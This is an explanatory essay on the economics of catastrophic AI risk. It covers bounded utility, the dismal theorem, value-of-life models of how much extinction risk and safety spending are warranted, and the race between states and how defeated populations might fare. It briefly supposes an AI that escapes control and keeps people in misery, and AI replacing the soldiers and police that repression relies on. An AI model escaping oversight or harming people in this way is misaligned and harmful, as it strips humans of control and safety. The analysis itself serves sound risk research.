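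According to the History of Economic Thought Website, Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that diminishing marginal utility isn't enough to resolve the St. Petersburg paradox, because the prizes can grow faster than the utility curve flattens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives a version with prizes of $10^2, $10^4, $10^8 and so on. With log utility, each prize is worth twice as much as the one before and half as likely, so the expected utility is still infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Kenneth Arrow argued for a lower limit as well, since the same game played with losses would otherwise be worth minus infinity. Bounded utility is still among the most popular answers to the paradox, according to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), which cites both men.

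No CRRA utility curve has both a floor and a ceiling. With γ above 1 it has only a ceiling, with γ below 1 it has only a floor, and log utility (γ = 1) has neither. For a curve to have both, γ has to be below 1 for the very poor and above 1 for the very rich, which is roughly the pattern Arrow expected.

It is less clear whether rationality requires utility to be bounded. Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility imply that it is, but *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum essay, offers a revised set that permits unbounded utility. A government that treated a loss as unlimited would still face the problem of the asteroid.

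### The dismal theorem and its critics

Uncertainty about how bad things could get may produce an infinite loss even if nobody expects consumption to reach zero. John Geweke warned in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that small changes in the assumed probabilities can determine whether expected utility exists. In one of his cases, which Nordhaus explains, expected utility is finite at every γ if the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose mean and spread are known. But if people have to estimate the mean and spread from past data, extreme outcomes become more likely, and expected utility is minus infinity when γ is above 1.

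Weitzman (2009) built this into his "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

1. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's. Nobody knows how widely y might vary, and people have to infer this from a limited number of observations.
2. Disasters are rare, so the data say little about them. The probability of a very large fall in y therefore shrinks slowly, as a power of the size of the fall.
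3. The value of an extra unit of consumption is c^(−γ), or e^(−γy), which grows exponentially as y falls.
4. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption has an infinite expected value.

More data makes a disaster look less likely, but no finite amount removes the problem. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should sacrifice almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the future.

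Weitzman did not recommend that. He set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die, and tied it to how much they would pay to avoid death. If a life is worth λ times a person's consumption, then

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1)).

With γ = 2 and λ = 100, D is about 1% of present consumption. With λ = 1,000, which he used to suggest the value of a whole civilisation, D is 0.1%. The expected value is then finite, but it depends heavily on λ, and nobody knows what λ should be for a civilisation.

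Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replied that the value of extra consumption to someone near death should be very large but finite. He would cap this marginal utility at the value of a life, or at some multiple of that value if future generations would also be lost. Because consumption can't fall below zero, the cap also limits how far utility can fall.

In the running example with γ = 2, suppose marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to 10% of today's level. A state should then accept up to a 0.05% chance of zero consumption to win 100 instead of settling for 50. If marginal utility stops rising at 1% of today's level, the acceptable chance is only 0.005%. Capping marginal utility makes a comparison possible, as Pindyck argued, but Weitzman was right that the answer depends on where the cap is set.

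Pindyck also points out that climate change is only one of many possible catastrophes. If there were 12, and preventing each looked worth 10% of national income, preventing them all would take 120%. A state in an AI race has a similar problem with subordination and catastrophe.

Nordhaus disputed the theorem's assumption about probabilities. He examined falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of at least 15% over a decade were common, but very deep ones were rare enough that the expected value of extra consumption would be infinite only at a γ of about 4 or more. This finding is reassuring about wars and depressions but much less informative about AI, because data on countries that survived can't show how likely an event without survivors is.

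He also noted that an unavoidable disaster has no bearing on policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be equally bad under every policy and would drop out of the comparison, much as the catastrophe terms cancel in Tan's model of the race. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answers that most policies change the probability of disaster but don't reduce it to zero. Using a common estimate of climate damage and a published estimate of the chance of extreme warming, he finds that welfare could be minus infinity under every policy once γ exceeds 1.5. Welfare then cannot rank the policies, and it likewise cannot rank racing against settling when both carry some chance of zero consumption. Millner concludes that the strongest objection to the theorem is that CRRA utility is unsuited to catastrophes.

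### Setting death at zero

The usual repair is the constant ū from Jones's formula, which lets death count as zero utility instead of zero consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Without ū, this formula would make life worse than death at every level of consumption when γ is above 1, because c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is then always negative.

Jones finds ū from the value of a year of life. Based on how much people pay to reduce small risks of dying, he puts that value at six times annual consumption for an average American. If average consumption is set to 1, an extra unit of consumption adds 1 unit of utility, so a year of life must be worth 6 units. That makes ū equal to 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

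The constant also determines the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The table gives that level in dollars and as a share of average US consumption, which Jones puts at about $40,000 a year. The last column shows, for the running example, the highest risk of death worth taking to win 100 instead of a secure 50.

| γ | ū | Life equals death at | In dollars a year | Acceptable risk of death |
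|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 | 0.25% | about $100 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 14% | about $5,700 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28% | about $11,000 | 0.002% |

Weitzman's formula gives the same 14% at γ = 2 if λ is 6. He got 1% because he compared the value of a whole life with one year's consumption, whereas Jones compares a year of life with a year's consumption.

### Lives that the formula ranks below death

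Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and they generally try hard to stay alive. Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people are not much better off than most humans throughout history. With γ = 2, a year of life at a fiftieth of US consumption scores −43, compared with 6 for an average American year, so it would take more than seven American years to make up for one such year. With log utility, the same year scores about 2, which is low but clearly better than death.

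The problem comes from using a formula to extend a figure based on Americans' spending to people who are far poorer. The formula goes wrong even at consumption levels above those where it implies life is worse than death. Jones notes that a year of life should be worth at least the consumption it contains, since a person has to be alive to enjoy it. At γ = 2, the formula violates this condition for anyone who consumes less than about 29% of the US average, or $11,400 a year.

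In a 2005 paper on world inequality, Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares used a γ of 0.8 and found that life would be no better than death at an income of about $350 a year in 1990s prices, a little over 1% of the American level. That threshold is much easier to reconcile with how poor people live than $5,700 is. But it also depends on how highly they valued life. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption, life would be better than death at any income on their curve.

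These errors matter a great deal when subordination might leave people poor, but little when an outcome is either death or great wealth. If defeat reduced an average American's consumption to a tenth of today's level, or $4,000 a year, that life would score −3 at γ = 2, so a state should prefer extinction to defeat. Log utility gives the same life a score of 3.7.

One solution is to use log utility below today's living standard and γ = 2 above it. The two curves have the same height and slope at that point, so they join smoothly. The combined curve still caps the value of great wealth at 7, but it doesn't rank billions of people's lives below death. It also fits Arrow's idea that γ should rise with wealth.

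The next table shows how many times as bad as subordination death would be, with both losses measured from a settlement of 50.

| Consumption after defeat | Log utility | γ = 2 | Combined curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 2.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A tenth of today's | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| A fiftieth of today's | 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

In the insurance example, racing was worthwhile if a catastrophe was less than about five times as bad as subordination. If a catastrophe means death and subordination leaves people at today's living standard, a state should race under log utility and hold back under γ = 2. On the combined curve, it should hold back unless subordination would leave its people with less than about two-thirds of today's consumption. A fairly small change in how well the losers would live can therefore reverse the decision.

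### Why log utility accepts more risk

Log utility accepts a much higher risk of death than γ = 2, even though it falls without limit near zero. That fall no longer matters because death now has a utility of 0 instead of minus infinity. The acceptable risk depends on how much utility victory adds compared with all the utility the person already has to lose.

With log utility, a settlement of 50 is worth 9.91 and a victory of 100 is worth 10.61. The difference is 6.5% of the value of victory, so the highest acceptable risk of death is 6.5%. At γ = 2, the two outcomes are worth 6.98 and 6.99, so victory adds almost nothing. Utility can't exceed 7 in this case, so even infinite consumption wouldn't justify giving up the settlement for a risk of death above 0.29%.

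Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can justify any risk short of certain death. Under log utility, someone assured of 50 times today's consumption should accept a 50% chance of dying if victory would bring about a million times today's consumption. Menger's objection to unbounded utility applies here too, and it is a good reason to distrust log utility when the prize is enormous.

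All these figures assume the settlement is secure. If the only alternative to racing were today's living standard, the acceptable risk of death for a prize of 100 would rise to 43% with log utility and 14% at γ = 2.

### What extinction adds to one's own death

For a person who cares only about their own survival, a 10% risk of human extinction is no worse than a 10% risk of dying in an accident. Jones treats the two alike, but acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse and that this would justify more caution. Extinction also kills everyone a person loves, ends the projects they hoped others would continue, and prevents all future lives.

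A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the loss, as Pindyck suggests doing for the loss of future generations. If extinction is ten times as bad as one's own death, the acceptable risk in the running example falls from 6.5% to about 0.7% with log utility, and from 0.14% to about 0.014% at γ = 2. The multiplier is a moral judgement that we can't infer from people's willingness to pay for safer cars.

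Counting future people doesn't always justify more caution, because they may also benefit from the prize. In Jones's simplest model, population size and the rate at which society discounts the future both cancel out, because each future person would consume more if AI went well and lose their life if it went badly. If victory made every later generation twice as rich as a settlement would, the acceptable risk would still be 6.5% or 0.14% with all of them counted.

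The cancellation fails if later generations would become rich anyway. Suppose a settlement would reach 100 after 50 years of ordinary growth. People born after that would gain nothing from the race and could lose everything. Giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk.

Scholars also disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. Millner observes that climate economists have tended to judge outcomes by the average well-being of the people who exist. By that standard, a disaster that painlessly killed nine-tenths of humanity would do no harm if the survivors were as well off as before. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed "critical level" from each person's well-being and adds up the results, so an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above that level.

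The choice of critical level affects how bad extinction looks. On the γ = 2 scale, a critical level of 3 would raise the acceptable risk in the running example from 0.14% to 0.25%, because each lost life would count for less while the gain from victory would stay the same. Millner finds that the approach also reduces the influence of extreme catastrophes on the overall result. If very few people survive, their suffering adds little to the total, however miserable each of them is.

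### How to value subjugation

The tables so far have treated subordination as a loss of consumption, which works only if poverty is the main harm. But a state that loses the race might end up rich and powerless. Suppose a victor gave the losers plenty but controlled their lives so closely that they valued each year of life half as much as an average American does now. At γ = 2, matching that value would mean treating them as if they consumed a quarter of today's average. The formula would then imply that an extra dollar was worth 16 times as much to them as to an average American, even though they already had plenty of money.

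A better method is to subtract the loss of freedom, F, separately, so that life under a rival is worth u(c) − F. One could estimate F the way health researchers value illness, by asking people how many years of life they would give up to avoid losing their freedom. Someone who would give up 10 of their remaining 40 years to stay free values freedom at a quarter of what their remaining life is worth.

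This greatly affects whether wealth can compensate for subjugation. At γ = 2, today's American life is worth 6 and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited consumption could add only 1. Anyone who would give up more than a sixth of their life to remain free would be worse off under a rival than they are today, however much they could consume. With log utility, some level of consumption would always make up for the loss. A person who would give up half their life for freedom would need about 20 times today's consumption.

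Subjugation might also be worse than death. Health researchers have long allowed for states worse than death. Paul Dolan's 1997 valuation of the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, set full health at 1 and death at 0. Interviews with about 3,000 British adults produced a score of −0.594 for the worst state, which combines extreme pain, extreme anxiety or depression, and an inability to wash, dress or get out of bed.

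If subordination were that bad, it would score about −3.6 on the scale used here. At γ = 2, it would then be 1.5 times as bad as death, measured from the settlement. Racing could be worthwhile even if it added almost 1.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction for every point it took off the risk of subordination. But the EQ-5D describes severe illness, not life under a foreign power, so although it shows that people can rank a life below death, it gives no reason to think that most defeated populations would.

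The method for scoring these states raises the problem of unlimited losses again. Researchers asked people to choose between dying immediately and spending some time in the bad state, followed by full health, for a total of ten years. If someone would accept only three months of the bad state before nine and three-quarter years of full health, that state scores −39. Researchers rescaled the negative scores so that none could fall below −1, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating the average but also involves a choice about how much weight to give the people who fear a state most.

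A government that tried to add up its citizens' fears of subjugation would face the same choice. Millner shows that society's total loss can be unlimited even if each person's loss is finite, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum however few they are. A small group who would accept almost any risk of death to avoid foreign rule could then commit everyone else to a race.

Treating subjugation as worse than death doesn't automatically favour racing either, because some catastrophes could leave survivors in a similar condition. Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among the unlikely disasters that deserve attention. If an AI that escaped control might keep people alive in misery, a shared catastrophe could also score below zero. Racing would then be favoured only if it reduced the chance of enslavement by a rival more than it increased the chance of enslavement by a machine.

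## What value-of-life figures imply for AI risk

The utility curves that set death at zero depend on one number, Jones's estimate that a year of an average American's life is worth six times what that person consumes in a year. The estimate comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay to reduce their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The VSL is then $10 million, even if nobody in the group would be willing to die for that sum.

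### How governments arrive at the figure

Most US estimates come from wages. Economists compare jobs that differ in danger and work out how much more the dangerous ones pay. If workers get an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the VSL is again $10 million, provided that they know the danger and could have taken a safer job. Economists also study what people pay for bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or simply ask them in surveys, which is the usual method in Europe, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

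The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from a formula that adjusts for prices and real incomes, not from new evidence about how people treat risk. For 2021, the department's main figure was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and two other agencies used about $12 million.

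In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency said that the old estimates had conveyed too much certainty.

### From a life to a year of life

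Suppose someone faces a small probability ε of losing a year of life. With death at zero, the expected loss is ε × u(c). Giving up a small amount of consumption, m, costs them m × u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility. The most they would pay to remove the risk is the m that makes the two equal, so m/ε = u(c)/u′(c). Dividing by c expresses the value of the year as a multiple of annual consumption:

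v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

Jones takes a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That comes to $250,000 a year, about six times consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption is 1, then v(1) = 6, and the CRRA curves give

v(c) = 6 + log c at γ = 1, and v(c) = 7c − 1 at γ = 2.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, slowly under log utility and quickly at γ = 2.

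The figure of six is sensitive to the inputs. The Department of Transportation's 2023 VSL of $13.2 million and that year's consumption of $56,000 per person give 5.9. A VSL of $10 million with the same consumption gives 4.5.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

The first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, has a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year brings a probability δ that it kills everyone. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and danger arrive at once. The survivors then keep the same consumption forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

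e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)),

where the first term is the chance of survival and e^(gT) is the survivors' consumption. Running the AI for a little longer brings growth worth g and costs δ × v(c) in expected lives, both as shares of annual consumption. The planner should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

Jones considers an AI that brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction. At the start, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption a year, while the growth is worth 10%. The AI should therefore run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, when the risk would offset the growth.

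With log utility, v(c) reaches 10 when log c is 4, or about 55 times today's consumption. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, v(c) reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57%, and the risk is 4%. At γ = 3, the planner runs the AI for 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%.

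If the annual risk is 2%, the danger costs 12% of consumption from the start, while the growth is worth only 10%. The planner should therefore never turn the AI on, even with log utility.

Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", and the model is most useful for showing how abruptly the recommended choice changes. With v(1) at 6, the planner should use the AI only if the annual risk is below 1.67%, which rules out an AI with a 2% annual risk. Dividing the same $10 million by a newer consumption figure lowers v(1) to 4.5 and raises the limit to 2.2%. A planner with log utility would then run the 2% AI for five years and accept a total risk of about 10%, while one with γ = 2 would run it for about ten months.

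### How large a one-time risk to accept

A decision to build superintelligence may look more like a single gamble, which is how Jones treats it in a second model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With AI, everybody may die at the outset, but otherwise growth is faster for good. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with safe AI).

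Jones calculates it for growth of 10% a year and for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
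| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, replacing fast growth with infinite consumption barely changes the acceptable level of risk, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Log utility has no ceiling, and Jones finds the risks it would justify for infinite consumption unappealing.

Longer life makes much more difference, as Bostrom's argument suggests. The size of the effect depends mostly on the discount rate. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1%. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, so a planner who cared only about years of life would accept a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. With a discount rate of 3% instead of 1%, the same calculation gives 12.5%.

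Lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, which gives the future more weight, reduces the acceptable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI doesn't lengthen life. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

That rise depends on counting a larger population as a better outcome. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tests how much this matters by letting AI double population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if every extra person counts fully, but it can fall to 8% if each one adds less to the total than the last. A state that races for the sake of its present citizens has no obvious reason to count the extra people at all.

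### How much to spend on making AI safer

The same value of life also gives a budget for safety. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a country should spend if AI is coming anyway and spending can lower the danger. The best budget satisfies

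s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life),

where s is the share of GDP to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk from 1% more spending, and the value of remaining life is about 180 years' consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

Jones's fuller model assumes that spending can remove only part of the danger and has diminishing returns. The central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model uses γ = 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

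| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Counting future people equal in number to today's | 29.5% |

Jones then runs the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP but is zero in a third of the runs. In the central case, the first dollar of spending yields about three dollars of benefit. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, that dollar would yield about 60 cents, and the country should spend nothing.

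Effectiveness therefore matters as much as the value of life, and nobody has measured it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school he couldn't give the right spending figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley avoid very large budgets by asking whether a fixed package of measures to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI would pass the test that US agencies apply to road safety. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as killing at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

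An average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. In a population of 330 million, the package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays immediately and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive.

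The package would pass a cost-benefit test even if it lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley argue for the 0.1-point figure rather than measuring it, but the AI spending passes with much room for error.

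Cooperation between countries makes more measures worth paying for. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### From a 1-in-10,000 risk to a 20% risk

The studies behind the value of a statistical life (VSL) typically concern changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000. An AI race might add several percentage points to the risk. Multiplying the value of life by the size of the risk works for Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 percentage points, but not for larger risks.

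The next table shows the permanent change in consumption that would balance an immediate risk of death for someone with today's average American consumption. Simple multiplication always gives a percentage change in consumption six times the risk.

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most they would give up to avoid it (log; γ = 2) | Least extra they would need to accept it (log; γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
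| 1% | 6% | 5.8%; 5.7% | 6.2%; 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45%; 38% | 95%; 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 70%; 55% | 350%; no amount is enough |

Multiplying a risk of death by the value of life overstates what people can pay to escape a large risk, since nobody can give up 120% of their consumption. It also understates how much compensation they would need to accept one. Racing for wealth means accepting a risk, so a state that prices the danger at six times consumption will race too readily.

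The table's results depend on the curves being accurate far from the choices people actually make. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner write that using CRRA utility to judge extinction risk is "uncharted territory".

### Richer and poorer countries

Comparisons between countries offer a rough check on γ. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) reply to Jones, reports that Europe's GDP per person is about half that of the United States and that estimates of its VSL are also about half as large. For someone with half the American level of consumption, log utility implies that a year of life is worth 44% of the American figure, while γ = 2 implies only 21%. On this evidence, log utility describes Europeans better. But the VSL estimates rely partly on different methods, and a comparison across a twofold difference in income can't show how people 50 times richer than today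 would value their lives.

If γ is nonetheless 2, rich and poor countries should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. In Jones's first model, an average American should use the AI only if its annual risk is below 1.67%. Someone with half as much consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. A poorer rival could reasonably go ahead with an AI that a richer state thinks too dangerous. Chevalier fears that if the United States accepted costly limits on AI, countries with a greater need for quick economic gains might respond by taking more risk.

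### What spending on asteroids suggests

Government spending suggests a lower value for lives lost in a catastrophe than for other lives, although many people feel that extinction is worse than the individual deaths it involves. Chevalier examines the US programme to find and deflect asteroids, which could destroy a city or a civilisation. By a rough estimate it cost $3 billion and lowered the chance of a strike fatal to Americans by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones would use for the same period.

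People may care about extinction even if little is spent on preventing it. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA shouldn't defend against asteroids. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the cost to one another because deflecting an asteroid protects everybody. Both problems apply to AI safety, so a budget that passes Jones's test may still get little political support.

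The evidence is weakest on subjugation. Workers don't accept lower wages to reduce the chance of living under a foreign power, and consumers can't buy protection against it. A VSL estimated from American wages also reflects life with current American freedoms, so the figure of six already includes whatever those freedoms are worth to people, but it doesn't show how much of that value would remain without them.

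### Why the losing outcomes need a joint price

Pindyck's point that catastrophes can't be valued one at a time applies to a state that fears both subordination and a shared catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example in which two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at that date.

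At γ = 2, people would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent one disaster if it were the only one. If a second disaster were also coming, they would give up 40% to prevent the first, because they would expect to be poorer and value extra consumption more. They would give up 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Preventing either disaster costs 35% of consumption, so each project looks worthwhile by itself. But after paying for one, people have less left to spend and the second is no longer worth its cost, so they do best to prevent exactly one.

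Martin and Pindyck use rough figures for seven real dangers, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism. They find that preventing each one is worth more than it costs, but that society should not prevent them all. At γ = 2, it should prevent all but climate change and earthquakes. At γ = 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. To account for deaths, they use a VSL of six times lifetime consumption, the same multiple Jones uses, and treat a 5% chance of dying as at least as bad as losing 25% of consumption.

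Jones's budget of 15.8% of GDP therefore can't simply be added to similar budgets for pandemics and nuclear war. The problem is worse for a racing state, because its spending to prevent subordination may make a shared catastrophe more likely. A settlement that works would lower both dangers with one policy, which Martin and Pindyck's method can represent by treating the two disasters as one.

### What changes when there is a rival

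Jones models a single planner who chooses for everybody, so if the planner decides against building the AI, nobody builds it. His 2025 slides list competition and race dynamics as an open question, and in the Stanford interview he called the contest between AI companies "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

A small extension of his second model shows what a rival does to the acceptable risk. Take γ = 2 and 10% growth, where the limit for a single planner is 4.9%. Suppose that a state which builds AI is sure to come first, that the risk, δ, is the same whoever builds it, and that if the state holds back, its rival builds AI anyway with probability r. The state should build when

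(1 − δ)W > r(1 − δ)L + (1 − r)U₀,

where W is the value of its own safe victory, L the value of living under a rival that won safely, and U₀ the value of a future without AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Loser shares AI's gains equally | Loser lives as if AI didn't exist | Losing is as bad as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
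| 50% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 52% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 34% | 90% |

If the loser would get the same benefits as the winner, having a rival does not change how much risk a state should accept, however determined the rival is. The worse life would be for the loser, the more risk a state should accept to avoid losing. A state that might race and still lose should accept less risk than the higher figures in the table.

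These limits also assume that racing doesn't make AI more dangerous. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to build AI, its AI would carry a 10% risk, and a race would raise the risk to 15%. The state should hold back if the loser would live as if AI didn't exist, even though 15% is far below the 34% in the table, but it should race if losing would be as bad as death.

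## How badly the losers would live under a rival's dominance

How much risk a state should take to avoid losing depends on what losing would be like. There are several very different outcomes between sharing equally in AI's benefits and dying.

| Outcome | How the losers live | Partial precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperous dependence | They govern themselves and grow rich, but rely on the victor's goodwill | West Germany and Japan under American protection after the Second World War |
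| Comfortable subjection | They live well but have little say in who rules them | Hong Kong since the national security law of 2020 |
| Impoverishment | The victor takes their resources or shuts them out of the gains | East Germany in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union dismantled factories as reparations |
| Persecution | The victor detains, exploits or forcibly assimilates particular groups | The Uyghurs in Xinjiang |
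| Killing | The victor destroys some or all of the losers | The Herero of South West Africa, now Namibia, from 1904 |

People in the same defeated country can fare differently. During the occupation of the Netherlands, Germany murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, while most other Dutch people survived.

### How models of the race score defeat

Most formal models simply assume how badly the loser would fare. Tan expects the loser's share of the market to be about zero. Roussel and colleagues let the loser get some spillover benefits, but in their model no defeat can be worse than getting nothing.

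Aarne and Petrie (2025) score defeat the same as catastrophe in *Part III* of a report on AI chips that can prove what computations they ran. They ask when two powers would keep an agreement to limit AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each power, winning a race is worth 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a power can expect to gain from secretly breaking the agreement only when its chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

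Aarne and Petrie concede that valuing defeat at 0, the same as destruction by AI, is probably unrealistic, because states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". If defeat is worth L instead, the threshold becomes (1/0.9 − L)/(1.5 − L). It falls from 74% to 61% if defeat is worth half as much as cooperation, and rises to 81% if defeat is worth −0.5.

A milder defeat makes cheating more tempting, because a state that cheats and fails has less to lose. But it gives a state whose rival is already racing less reason to join, because that state has less to fear from staying out.

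### Whether the victor would need the losers

A victor that doesn't care about the losers may still treat them tolerably if it needs their work or fears their resistance. In 1941 Germany, expecting a short war, let Soviet prisoners starve, and about two million had died by early 1942. As labour ran short, it put more of the survivors to work and the death rate fell. But needing people's labour doesn't guarantee decent treatment. In the Congo Free State, King Leopold II's agents killed and mutilated people to make others gather rubber.

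If AI did nearly all useful work, losers would have much less to offer. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, compares this future to life in states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both states provide citizens with free schooling and healthcare. These countries are better evidence that a government can keep people comfortable without giving them much political power.

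AI could also make resistance harder. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear that machines would replace the soldiers and police that repression has depended on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that ordinary people could lose revolt as a last resort, because a government might be able to predict unrest and stop it before it began.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends the argument to strikes, which no longer put pressure on a ruler if machines can replace the strikers. Machines could replace even the ruler's closest allies.

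Amodei emphasises conscience in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that the people who carry out an autocrat's orders "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He fears that AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.

Surveillance on that scale used to require an enormous staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and nearly 190,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the money and labour this takes. The paper also notes that police departments across the United States have used AI to predict crime, so the tools aren't confined to autocracies.

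The need for human agents has usually protected a ruler's own people better than it has protected foreigners. An occupying army doesn't come from the population it controls, and soldiers have often been willing to massacre people they saw as enemies or inferiors. Holding down a large, hostile population has also required many troops, which gave victors a reason to compromise or leave. Cheap machines could remove that reason, and this may be the bigger change for a conquered country.

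### What generosity would cost

A very rich victor could make the losers comfortable at little cost to itself. Suppose it controls all 100 units of consumption in the running example and values the losers' well-being at a fraction w of its own. If both populations are the same size, the victor's best choice is to give the losers

100w/(1 + w) with log utility, and 100√w/(1 + √w) at γ = 2.

A victor that cared about the losers 1% as much as about itself would give them about 1 unit (today's living standard) with log utility, or 9 units at γ = 2. If it cared only 0.1% as much, they would get 0.1 or 3 units. These amounts are proportional to the total, so if AI made the victor another hundred times richer, the losers would also get a hundred times more.

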